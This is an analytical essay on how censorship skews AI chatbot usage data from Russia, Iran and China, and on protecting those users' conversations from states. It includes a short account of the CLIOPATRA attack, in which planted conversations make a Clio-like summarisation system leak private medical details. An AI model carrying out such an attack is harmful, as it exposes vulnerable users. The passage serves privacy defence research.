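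Cost could have a similar effect. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) reports that the government plans to spend 60 billion roubles on traffic filtering over three years, and that its digital ministry wants to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users. That would push out poorer people first. Mobile networks are also unreliable. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, counted by a VPN provider. Home connections often kept working, so people who rely on their phones were more likely to drop out of the data.

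Kolomychenko doubts that the state will manage to block VPNs, because newer tools disguise their traffic as ordinary web browsing. But blocking even some users can make those who remain less typical.

### How many Russians use ChatGPT

ChatGPT ranks first among AI assistants in two Russian polls but third in one mobile operator's data. TASS's *Poll reveals over half of Russian Internet users utilized AI in 2025* (2025) reports a September survey by the state-run pollster VCIOM in which ChatGPT led with 27%, followed by YandexGPT with 23% and DeepSeek with 20%. In December, TASS reported another VCIOM poll, in which ChatGPT had 38% and Yandex's Alice 18%. The www1.ru article *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* reports that data from the operator Beeline for the first quarter of 2026 put Alice at 67%, DeepSeek at 29% and ChatGPT at 7%.

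These percentages have different denominators. The December poll covered internet users. TASS's article on the September poll describes the sample as adult residents, but its headline refers to internet users. It is also unclear whether the 27% is a share of the whole sample or only of the 51% who had used AI. If it is a share of AI users, ChatGPT's share of the whole sample would be about 14% (0.27 × 0.51). The article also puts AI use at 81% among people over 34 and 41% among younger people, which is almost certainly the wrong way round. It would be safer to check VCIOM's own tables before relying on the poll.

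Beeline's three shares add up to 103%, so some people must use more than one assistant. The shares are presumably of AI users, and Beeline also finds that one in nine Russians uses AI. Taken literally, these figures mean that ChatGPT reaches 7% of 11%, or less than 1% of the population.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Beeline can't see most ChatGPT users. Russians normally reach ChatGPT through a VPN, so Beeline sees only a connection to the VPN's server. Alice and DeepSeek work without a VPN, so Beeline can see their users. Some of the 7% may be people who opened ChatGPT with the VPN off and got an error. If the 27% and the 7% were shares of the same group, Beeline would have to miss about three quarters of ChatGPT's users for both figures to be right, which is quite possible.

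Age offers a way to test this explanation. Beeline found that people aged 35 to 55 were the most active AI users. But *Almost a third of Russians use AI at least once a month* (www1.ru, 2025) cites figures from the audience-research company Mediascope showing monthly use of 52% among teenagers and 51% among people aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% overall. Young people are also the heaviest VPN users, so Beeline would be expected to miss them. Some of the difference might also arise because parents hold their children's phone contracts.

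The polls could also overstate how many people use ChatGPT. Levada Center's *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025) asked about "artificial intelligence, ChatGPT, neural networks, etc." together, and many people may likewise use "ChatGPT" as a name for any chatbot. Customers whose reseller has secretly swapped in another model would also tell a pollster that they use ChatGPT.

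The estimates of overall AI use in Russia are no closer together:

| Source of the figure | Period | Who was counted | Use of any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levada Center | March 2025 | All adults, interviewed at home | 17% |
| VCIOM, reported by TASS | September 2025 | Adults, possibly only internet users | 51% in the past year |
| Mediascope, reported by www1.ru | October 2025 | Population, including teenagers | 26% a month, 5% a day |
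| Beeline, reported by www1.ru | Early 2026 | People visible in an operator's network data | About 11% |
| Microsoft | Early 2026 | Ages 15 to 64, scaled up from Windows data | 9.5% |

The figures differ partly because they cover different periods, and more people use AI at least once in a year than on a given day. Levada's survey is the best guide to who the users are, because its sample represents all adults and it reports their age and education. AI use was 38% among people under 24 and 54% among students, but about 5% among people aged 55 and over. None of these sources gives a reliable number of Russian ChatGPT users.

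Business use complicates the count further. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-OSS model handled 7.5% of the text processed on Yandex's platform for business customers. OpenAI lets anyone download this model, and Yandex runs it on its own cloud, so these Russians' requests go to Yandex rather than OpenAI.

### Iran

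Most internet users in Iran get around the blocks. Filter.Watch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) compares two surveys by the Iranian Students Polling Agency (ISPA), which found that 78.6% of users relied on VPNs or similar tools in June 2025 and 74.4% in June 2026. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026) cites a separate figure of about 82% from the Tehran Chamber of Commerce's e-commerce association.

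The apparent four-point fall between the two ISPA surveys is hard to interpret. In 2025 interviewers phoned 1,203 people for an e-commerce association, and in 2026 they met 4,060 people in person for the communications ministry. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points, so the fall probably isn't just noise. But some people who would admit to using a VPN over the phone might deny it face to face, especially to someone working for the government. Users may also be giving up because the blocking has worn them out, as Filter.Watch suggests.

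Such high rates limit how far VPN users can differ from internet users as a whole. If a quarter of people are absent from the data and differ from the rest by 20 points on some question, selection bias produces an error of 5 points (0.25 × 20). In China, with perhaps 95% absent, the same difference would produce an error of 19 points. The limit doesn't apply to AI logs, because only some of Iran's VPN users also use an assistant.

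In Iran, getting past the blocks increasingly depends on being able to pay. In 2025, 15.2% of internet users had a paid circumvention tool. A year later, 18.2% of users spent up to 500,000 tomans (about $2.65) a month on these tools, 6.3% spent between 500,000 and a million, and 6% spent more. If these are all shares of internet users, as they seem to be, about 30% now pay, twice the share in 2025.

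Prices were far higher during the wartime shutdown. Payande, who interviewed ten people in Iran, found that a gigabyte of open internet access had cost about 100,000 rials before the war and sold for 4 to 7 million during it, 40 to 70 times as much. Filter.Watch's *The Right to Internet*, based on interviews with 16 adults and four teenagers, found prices as high as $17.65 per gigabyte. At that price, someone earning the minimum wage of $0.48 an hour would have to work nearly 37 hours to buy one gigabyte.

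Those who kept paying were mostly people whose income depended on access, such as programmers, currency traders and online shop owners. Older people, poorer people and people with offline jobs largely gave up and went back to satellite television and phone calls. Among about 30 acquaintances, a trader in Tehran could name only three who still had access. Several interviewees had lost access to ChatGPT and turned to GapGPT, an Iranian chatbot they considered much worse. Twenty interviews can't give national percentages, but they suggest that programmers make up a larger share of Iranian users whenever prices rise.

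### When the state chose who was online

Iran cut most people off from the global internet twice in early 2026. It first did so on 8 January, during a violent crackdown on nationwide protests, and partly restored access on 18 January. The second shutdown started on 28 February, when American and Israeli airstrikes began, and lasted until late May.

The country's international connections stayed up throughout. The authorities blocked everything by default and made exceptions for approved users, a system known as a whitelist, instead of blocking particular sites. Some of these users had special SIM cards called "white SIMs". Telecom companies also offered selected firms and researchers a restricted service called "Pro Internet". A government spokesperson said openly that access went to those "who can better deliver the message".

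In *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few*, ASL19, which studies internet censorship in Iran, tracked 97 Iran-based accounts on the social network X that had paid for verification. Between 8 and 18 January, 64 of them kept posting, with 1,368 posts in total, or about two per account per day. These accounts belonged mainly to state-affiliated journalists, academics and media outlets. From 28 February to 23 April, 90 accounts posted 40,591 times, or about eight times per account per day. By then the group also included members of parliament, military channels and lesser-known government supporters.

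Many of their posts supported the state. In January they described the protesters as terrorists and foreign agents, and during the war some falsely reported that Iran had shot down advanced American jets. A foreigner reading posts from Iran in those weeks would have got the impression that Iranians largely supported their government.

The study can't show how common such accounts were among everyone still online. ASL19 took them from a website that tracks accounts that stay connected during shutdowns, so the sample could only contain accounts that had stayed connected. The study also left out anyone without a paid badge and people who got through on black-market connections. Not everyone on the whitelist spoke for the government. One member of parliament on it had criticised internet filtering, though ASL19 thinks including such people helped the state preserve an appearance of debate.

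ASL19 studied X, not chatbots, but an open connection that reaches one can usually reach the other. Conversations from Iran in March 2026 are therefore unusually likely to come from official journalists, approved companies or people who could afford the black market. Some of their questions would be about ordinary things, such as recipes or their children's homework. An analyst would notice the problem by comparing the number of active accounts each day with independent measurements of Iranian internet traffic.

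Dropping the shutdown weeks would remove the worst of the distortion, but it wouldn't restore the earlier mix of users, because Iranian traffic was still below its pre-January level in late July. Records from before 8 January 2026 are safer for describing Iranian users, although researchers can't use them to study how the war and the killings affected people's opinions.

### Who is over- and under-represented

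The table compares users of foreign online services with the general public. Users of foreign AI assistants are probably even younger and better educated than users of those services, at least in Russia, where students were three times as likely as other adults to use AI.

| Country | Over-represented | Under-represented | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Software engineers, academics, educated city residents, staff of firms with approved VPNs | Most of the population, above all Uyghurs and others at high risk of punishment | Weak: traffic from one region in 2023 and older surveys |
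| Russia | People under 24, better-off people, graduates, readers of online news and, to a lesser degree, critics of Putin | Older and poorer people, television viewers | Good for VPN use, poor for ChatGPT |
| Iran, outside shutdowns | People who can pay for a reliable connection, people who work online | Poorer and older people, the 24% of internet users who use only domestic social media | Good for VPN use, interviews only for who drops out |
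| Iran, during shutdowns | State media, officials, approved firms and researchers, buyers of black-market access | Almost everyone else | Good on who had approval, poor on how many people got through without it |

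## Protecting users before their conversations are kept or studied

People who get past the blocks leave conversations on servers abroad, and some could go to prison at home for what they wrote. Because nobody can undo a leak, developers have to decide how to protect these users before keeping their conversations, and researchers have to do the same before studying them.

### Who could obtain a conversation

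Some of a developer's staff can read chats. OpenAI's software scans for signs of danger and flags conversations to human reviewers, who report a user to the police if they see an imminent risk to others. These reports can reach authorities in other countries. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes how OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his son. The FBI told the Brazilian authorities, who arrested him. Staff findings can also become public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered OpenAI's description of requests from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement.

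A court can make a company keep conversations it had promised to delete. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve its output logs. Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order extended to temporary chats and to API outputs that OpenAI used to delete after 30 days. TechRound (2025) reports that the duty ended on 26 September.

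The newspaper's side also wanted to see logs, but OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the requested transcripts had nothing to do with the case (The Decoder, 2025). A second judge rejected the company's privacy objection and upheld an order to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March 2026 the court demanded another 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

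American investigators can also ask for one person's chats. heise online's *Precedent* describes the first known order of this kind, from the Department of Homeland Security. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts, over four times as many as a year earlier.

A prosecutor in Tehran can't easily get users' chats through American courts, but could get them from a breach. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but others could have copied the data first.

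Resellers can also log everything that passes through them. According to www1.ru (2024), the Russian firm MTS AI warned that more than 10 million Russians risked exposing confidential data through fake or third-party versions of ChatGPT and similar services. MTS AI develops competing models, so it had a reason to favor a high estimate.

Encrypting messages on their way to OpenAI doesn't hide a chat history from police who have the user's unlocked phone. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* documents how Russian authorities used tools made by the Israeli company Cellebrite to extract data from the phone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov and help prosecute him. That case didn't specifically involve chatbot records, but the same kind of extraction could reach them.

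A state has most power over a company on its own territory. Chinese police detained the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot with 116,000 registered users, after explicit content was found in its chat histories, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court relied on 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that the court classed 3,618 of these segments, from 141 users, as obscene. It convicted the developers, but the figures imply that the authorities could tell which chats belonged to which user.

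### What a conversation could cost its author

The danger is greatest in Iran. In July 2026 its intelligence ministry published a list of "hostile" media outlets, online pages and influencers. Sending them videos, images or information can bring 5 to 10 years in prison and a permanent ban from public service, Filter.Watch reports. Other activity "against national security" can bring 10 to 15 years or more in prison, or a charge of "corruption on earth", which can carry the death penalty. The judiciary also asked citizens to report online offences and called for a special unit to monitor the internet.

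The directive covers contact with media, not the use of chatbots. But someone who asks ChatGPT to translate a video caption and mentions that it is for a channel on the list creates a dated record of what they meant to do.

In Russia, deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content has been punishable by a fine since September 2025, and a court could decide that a question to a chatbot counts as a search. In China, police in Sichuan punished a woman for publishing fake news that the chatbot Doubao had written. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the police found it while patrolling public posts, so the case doesn't show that they read her chats.

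There seems to be no publicly documented case of China, Russia or Iran using a chatbot log to punish a user for political speech. This is only mildly reassuring, because such use could go unreported. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years, but even US police don't have to present all the evidence they obtain. In Iran, political trials are often closed, and the authorities may not need a chat log if they have an informer or a seized phone.

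The American cases show how useful such records are to a prosecutor. A student in Missouri let the police search his phone, and they arrested him over what he had typed into ChatGPT on the night someone damaged 17 cars. Among other things, he had asked whether anyone could know it was him, and he later pleaded guilty.

### Why removing names is not enough

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) checked how much personal information was left in WildChat after its creators had run a program to remove it. The researchers ran a commercial detector on samples of English conversations, including a main sample of 5,000 with one conversation per internet address. The detector found personal information in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% mentioned something sensitive that such detectors don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

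The 70% figure overstates how many people one could identify, because the detector also counts organisations, dates and the names of fictional characters. But some conversations contain much more revealing details. One user pasted a recommendation letter that named an associate professor at a Chinese university and gave a student's courses and marks. Another pasted code containing an Alibaba programmer's name and work email address.

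Personal information was detected in about half of the translation requests. This matters for the users studied here because those who use an assistant to deal with foreign employers or universities may paste in whole letters. The sample was entirely in English, and software that removes personal information may well miss more of it in Persian or Uyghur.

Someone can also be recognisable without a name. If the person in Shiraz had mentioned two brothers, a pistachio orchard and an appointment with a notary on Tuesday, the notary would know who it was. WildChat also links conversations from the same internet address through a code called a hash, so details from ten chats that are harmless on their own can together identify one person. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older type, so a computer could hash them all and look for a match, unless the publisher mixed in a secret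 value.

States can combine these clues with records the public never sees. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes a plan by Russia's FSB to link media monitoring with closed databases so that officers could look up people and events. The contractor never delivered a working system, but the plan shows the kind of search developers should expect.

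### Whether to collect, and for how long

Users are safest when a company doesn't store their conversations at all. The company has to process a question to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep the text afterwards. Ratings need particular care because a thumbs-down can cause OpenAI or Anthropic to store the whole conversation. A developer could instead keep the rating and a broad topic, and ask the user for separate permission before saving the text. It would then learn, for example, that people disliked its answers about inheritance, but it often wouldn't learn why.

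The longer a company keeps conversations, the more of them a breach can expose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company holds a year of chats from 100,000 people in Iran, one in 500 of them wrote something punishable, and a tenth of those are identifiable. That makes 20 people. If there is a 1% chance each year of a breach that gives the chats to the state, and each person would spend five years in prison, the expected harm is 0.01 × 20 × 5, or one year of imprisonment for every year the company keeps such an archive.

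Deleting chats after 30 days instead of a year would cut the exposed archive to about a twelfth, if usage were steady. But the court order against OpenAI suspended this kind of deletion. Courts can override retention limits, which is a good reason not to store sensitive text in the first place.

Whether to keep a country label is a harder choice. Researchers need the label to measure how Iranians use the service, but anybody who steals the database can use it to filter for Iranians. In 2024 Anthropic's analysis tool did not support analysis by geography. By September 2025 the company was publishing usage by country, inferred from IP addresses, as Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* describes.

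A company could instead work out the country when a request arrives, add one to that country's count for the topic, and then discard the country label. An analyst who later found that half the "German" users were really Iranian couldn't correct the counts. Discarding the label also does little to protect users if the company keeps the text, since the language of a conversation, such as Uyghur, can still suggest where the user is from.

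### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study conversations without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
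3. A clustering program groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
7. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

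Tamkin and colleagues had a model grade text for privacy on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no final group description scored below 4. The grader was right 98% of the time on a separate test set.

A score of 3, which is acceptable on the scale, means that a description could narrow the author down to a few thousand people. That protects the author reasonably well from a curious neighbour, but an intelligence service with travel and phone records could narrow the group much further.

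The protections also depend on what Anthropic uses the tool for. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This has let Anthropic catch spammers and resellers, but it also means the underlying records remain identifiable inside the company.

Relying on summaries also reduces accuracy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the summaries. If a researcher asks what each user values, the model will produce a value even for someone who only wanted a book recommendation, so the company advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". It had three outside research teams test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the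 chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groupings on Claude data.

#### Attacks on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider who plants conversations can make such a system leak private information. On a local copy of Clio, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers the attack impractical against the real system, because the attacker wouldn't know the study's dates or questions in advance and the planted chats would have to be randomly sampled and pass review.

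Sampling is probably the best of these defences. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, any particular conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included, no matter how many others an attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside studies give more people a motive to attack and inside knowledge of the design. They argue for formal guarantees instead of layers of filters.

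The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy. A system adds random noise so that, for any possible result,

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it),

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including a person can make any result at most about 10.5% likelier. This is fairly easy for counts. It is much harder for written descriptions, which is why Tamkin and colleagues relied on filters and tests instead.

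Anthropic also hired privacy experts at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results of its outside studies. They had two weeks and couldn't identify anyone. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) assumes an intruder who has only public information and the company's published data. The audit is good evidence that a journalist or a stalker couldn't identify users, but weaker evidence about a state that also holds phone, bank and border records.

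### When a small group identifies a person

Suppose that 40,000 people in the Iranian city of Yazd use an assistant. Of these, 40 write in Balochi, a minority language, and two of those 40 ask how to avoid military service. A table could report these two users without naming them, but the police could combine it with the army's records of which young men in Yazd have failed to report for service. If only three of those men speak Balochi, the police have three suspects.

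Suppose the company hides every number below 20. Its table shows that 840 people in Yazd asked about avoiding service, of whom 811 wrote in Persian and 27 in Azerbaijani, and leaves the Balochi row blank. Anybody can work out that two people wrote in Balochi (840 − 811 − 27 = 2). Anthropic recognises this problem but treats it as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about a person, a small group or an organisation, as it would here.

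The company could also hide the Azerbaijani figure, so that subtraction gives only a combined total of 29. Publishing Balochi figures only for the whole country, not by city, would be safer still.

Even a large group can expose its members if they all asked about the same thing. If 60 people in Yazd wrote in Balochi and all 60 asked about military service, a neighbour who knew that one of them used the assistant in Balochi would know that person had asked about military service. Minimum group sizes are also based on accounts, and one person can have several, so a group may contain fewer people than the minimum.

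Higher minimum group sizes protect people but remove small groups from the results. If 1% of a sample of 2,000 Iranian users asked about military service, that would be 20 people. A minimum of 50 would exclude the topic, and a careless reader might conclude that nobody in Iran asks about it. Researchers should therefore report how many conversations they dropped because the groups were too small. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which makes this reporting more important.

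### What to publish

In Anthropic's pilot, each research group studied about 250,000 conversations but received only group descriptions and counts. Staff reviewed every description beforehand and withheld those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. A study of Iran or China should take the same care with descriptions of how users get around the state's blocks, because a censor could use a description that names a working VPN to block it. A description could also identify a VPN by accident. The Imperial College team linked one description to a popular open-source project because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

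Dates need the same caution as places. During Iran's shutdowns, so few people were online that even a daily count for the whole country might describe a small group. Monthly figures, published after a delay, would reveal less.

### Whether these users have agreed

The strongest argument for studying the logs is that developers would otherwise improve their models without taking these users into account. Developers also need some way to notice when a model's answers put users in danger, for example if an assistant advises Iranians to send evidence of police violence to a channel on the ministry's list.

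These users probably have not meaningfully agreed to be studied. General terms of service cover the use of aggregated data, and a user in an unsupported region has accepted terms that forbid them to use the service. They may have clicked through the terms in a foreign language because that was the only way to get access. WildChat asked for consent more openly, but people who had no other way to use a model had little bargaining power.

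The risk can also change after someone agrees. An Iranian who consented in June 2026 did so before the July directive. If they used a pseudonym and a throwaway email address, the company may be unable to warn them or ask for consent again. Requiring real names would make consent easier to manage, but it would also make the record far more dangerous to the user.

Anthropic's interview studies come closer to proper consent, because people choose to take part in a particular study and Anthropic says it shares their answers according to choices they make during the session. A developer could ask users in repressive states for consent in their own language, explain who might obtain the text, and give them a code to delete it later without revealing who they are. Publishing broad counts without asking seems defensible if the company keeps no extra text to produce them. Keeping whole conversations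 to study people's values seems to require consent, even if the user would probably have given it. Nobody has asked the other people in the conversation either, such as the brothers in Shiraz.

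## Working out which records come from which country

To work out which records come from Iran, Russia or China, most services rely on the IP address, the number a server sends its reply to. Registries give out these addresses in blocks to internet providers, and database companies keep tables of who uses each block and where. When a request arrives, the service looks up its address in one of these tables and records the country listed.

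A VPN or proxy passes the request on from its own address, so looking up that address returns the server's country instead of the user's. Companies that maintain IP location databases try to flag the addresses of VPNs and of hosting firms, which rent out servers, as well as anycast addresses, which machines in several places share. Anthropic leaves out conversations from all three kinds of address when it compares countries. Someone in Shiraz who uses a VPN server in Frankfurt is counted as German if the database misses the VPN, and is left out of the comparison if the database catches it.

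Dropping VPN traffic makes sense for measuring Germany, where it removes a few locals and many foreigners, but it removes nearly all the users in a country where people need a VPN to connect. A researcher interested in Iran should keep the conversations flagged as VPN traffic in a separate group, marked "country unknown", and look for other evidence of where they came from.

### Seychelles and Singapore

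Errors in the labels show up most clearly in small countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, introduced a measure of how heavily each country uses Claude:

index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of working-age people.

An index of 2 means that people in a country use Claude twice as much as its population would predict. In August 2025 Seychelles was in the lower middle of the ranking, with an index between 0.37 and 0.85. By November its index was many times higher than that of any comparable country. An outside analyst, in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), called it a "glaring outlier" and suspected VPN or proxy traffic.

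Seychelles has only about 120,000 people, so about 20 conversations in a sample of a million would give it an index of 1. Another 2,000 from elsewhere, wrongly counted as coming from Seychelles, would raise the index to around 100.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff et al., 2026) had in fact left Seychelles out of its geographic comparisons for November, which the analyst thought it should have done, because a large fraction of usage there was "abusive traffic". The traffic could be both abusive and routed through proxies, since people who run abusive accounts have good reason to hide their location, but neither explanation shows where they were. Anthropic dropped the US state of Wyoming for the same reason, so a sudden jump in usage is a sign that something is wrong with the traffic, but not necessarily that people are getting around a national block.

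Singapore is harder to judge. Its index was 4.57 in August 2025, second only to Israel's 7.00, based on about 5,400 conversations. If Singaporeans used Claude at the British rate of 2.67, about 3,150 of those conversations would be theirs and the other 2,250 would be misplaced traffic, equal to 0.2% of the whole sample. That much could have lifted Singapore from around twelfth place to second. It would have had to come from addresses that the database hadn't flagged, such as home connections that their owners rent out as proxies.

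But Singaporeans also seem to use a lot of AI. Misra and colleagues estimated from Microsoft's Windows data that 58.6% of working-age people there used it, compared with 34.5% in Australia. That is 1.7 times the Australian rate, whereas Singapore's figure on the Claude index was only 1.1 times Australia's. The comparison is rough, because Israel, which leads on the Claude index, had only 33.9% on Microsoft's measure. Still, Singaporeans' own use could explain the country's rank in 2025. Qian's suspicion is about April 2026, when Singapore had moved up to first, and Chinese users may account for part of that use.

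Assigning records to the wrong country can also affect global conclusions. Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted usage in February, up from 45% in November, and concluded that global inequality in AI use had persisted. If more people in unsupported regions had begun to connect through proxies in those 20 countries, the measured gap would have widened even if nobody in those countries used Claude more.

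### How Microsoft's method hides national differences

Microsoft's estimates have a different weakness. Misra and colleagues have little data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China. The lower the proportion of a country's users who share data, the more they blend its figure with the global average, though countries with above-average rates of data sharing keep their own figure. They designed the blending for places such as parts of Europe, where most Windows users opt out.

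With invented numbers, suppose that 30% of Windows users worldwide visit AI sites:

| Country | Its own figure | Weight on its own figure | Figure after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1 | 28% |
| B | 50% | 0.1 | 32% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 20% |

People in B use AI five times as much as people in A, but the two countries look almost the same after blending. When two countries have the same weight, the blended gap is the real gap multiplied by that weight, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 4 points. Blending can also reverse the order of countries, as when A appears well ahead of C although people in C use AI twice as much as people in A.

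Pulling uncertain figures towards an average is a common and reasonable way to deal with small samples, but a low rate of agreement to share data does not necessarily mean a small sample. If only 2% of Russia's Windows users shared data, that could still be a very large number of computers. The main concern would be that those users were unusual, and pulling their figures towards the global average would not fix this, because that average provides no information about Russians.

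Microsoft then adjusts the blended figure for how many people own computers and how much they use phones. The published gap between Iran (12.6%) and Russia (9.5%) could therefore come largely from differences in computer ownership and phone use, and be based on hardly any evidence about AI from either country.

Growth rates need the same caution. Microsoft lists Iran (up 31.4%) and Russia (up 24.6%) among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The global average grew by about 18%. If Iranians' habits and the weight had stayed the same, blending could have raised Iran's estimate by roughly 18% at most, so that alone can't explain the whole increase. Some of the growth may be real, and the weight may also have changed. In the example, if country A's weight fell from 0.2 to 0.1, its figure would rise from 26% to 28% even if nobody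 there used AI any more than before. An internet shutdown that stopped computers from sending data might lower the weight in this way.

### Russian and Chinese users in WildChat

WildChat lets researchers outside the companies read conversations labeled by country. To collect them, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users had to agree twice to have their chats published. Of the users' IP addresses, 15.55% were in Russia and 10.02% in China.

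Relative to population, Russia appears in the data about 15 times as often as China, a gap surely too large to be explained by interest in chatbots alone. China began blocking Hugging Face in 2023, while the data was being collected, and a Chinese user with a VPN would have been recorded under another country. Someone with the data could check whether Chinese-language chats from Japan, Singapore and the United States increased as those from mainland addresses fell. The size of the shift would roughly indicate how many people had moved to VPNs.

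The shares also depend on where people heard about the page. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of a million chats. Chinese made up 13.38% of the exchanges in WildChat and 2.46% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Russian made up 11.61% and 2.77%. Neither set of figures is a reliable measure of national demand for AI.

Zhao and colleagues expected the host site to attract mostly IT workers and thought that links on Reddit had brought in others. Many visitors may have worked in IT, but only 6.7% of a sample of English conversations were about coding, while 61.9% were requests for help with writing, much of it creative. The page also appealed to people who wanted to use GPT-4 for free or stay anonymous. Software flagged about a tenth of users' messages as toxic, and most of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. A study of "what Russians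 ask" based on WildChat would therefore partly reflect what people ask when they don't have to log in.

### Clues other than the address

A record's language can't identify its country, but it rules most countries out. Script narrows the list further. People in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia write Chinese in simplified characters, while those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mostly use traditional ones. Tajiks speak a form of Persian but usually write it in Cyrillic, so their writing is easy to tell from that of Iranians.

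Browsers also send a list of preferred languages, which can distinguish the Chinese used in mainland China from the Chinese used in Singapore. Zhao and colleagues found that people's IP addresses sometimes changed in the middle of a conversation but that these browser details rarely did, because they belong to the device. Using a VPN therefore doesn't change the language setting, and someone who moves from Wuhan to Singapore will probably keep the same setting.

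The time of day when a record was created helps identify its country when the possible countries are far apart. Persian speakers in Los Angeles, for example, are asleep for much of the Iranian working day. But the time of day can't distinguish Moscow from Istanbul or Minsk, which are in the same time zone. Nor can it distinguish mainland China from Singapore, Taiwan or Hong Kong, because all of China officially uses Beijing time, which is also the time in those places.

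Holidays can help separate records from places in the same time zone. Mainland China takes about a week off from 1 October and works some weekends to make up for it, while Singapore does neither. A drop in office work during that week would reveal mainland users as a group, but it couldn't identify individual users with confidence.

Payment details are a poor guide to a user's country. OpenAI rejects cards from outside its supported countries, so a paying customer in Tehran must have borrowed or bought a foreign card, which shows who helped them pay rather than where they live. Free users have no card on record.

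The topic of a question can strongly suggest a user's country, as when someone asks about the *gaokao*, the Chinese university entrance exam, or about buying a government-built flat in Singapore. But emigrants also ask about schools, property and passports back home. Using topics can also make the analysis circular. If an analyst labels accounts "Chinese" because they mention the *gaokao*, then finds that Chinese users worry about exams, the finding is a product of the labelling. Analysts therefore have to assign countries without using any topic they intend to measure. The next section uses some of the same clues to recognise state-linked operators.

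### A Chinese-language account in Singapore

Bayes' rule shows how much these clues are worth together. It starts with the odds before seeing a clue and multiplies them by how much more common the clue is in one group than in the other:

new odds = old odds × (share of group 1 with the clue ÷ share of group 2 with the clue).

Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts with Singapore addresses, 200 belonging to people in mainland China and 800 to residents of Singapore. The odds that a random account is from the mainland are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The account in question contains messages in simplified Chinese and is active from morning to late evening, Beijing time. All the percentages below are invented.

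| Clue | Mainland users | Singapore residents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes mainly in Chinese | 90% | 15% | 6 |
| Uses simplified characters (among those who write in Chinese) | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Active during the day and evening, Beijing time | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Browser set to mainland Chinese (among those who write in Chinese) | 80% | 40% | 2 |

Writing in Chinese raises the odds to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The script and the hours of use leave the probability at 60%, because Singapore uses the same script and keeps the same time, so both have a ratio of 1. The browser setting doubles the odds to 3, a probability of 75%, so one in four accounts with all these features would still belong to someone living in Singapore.

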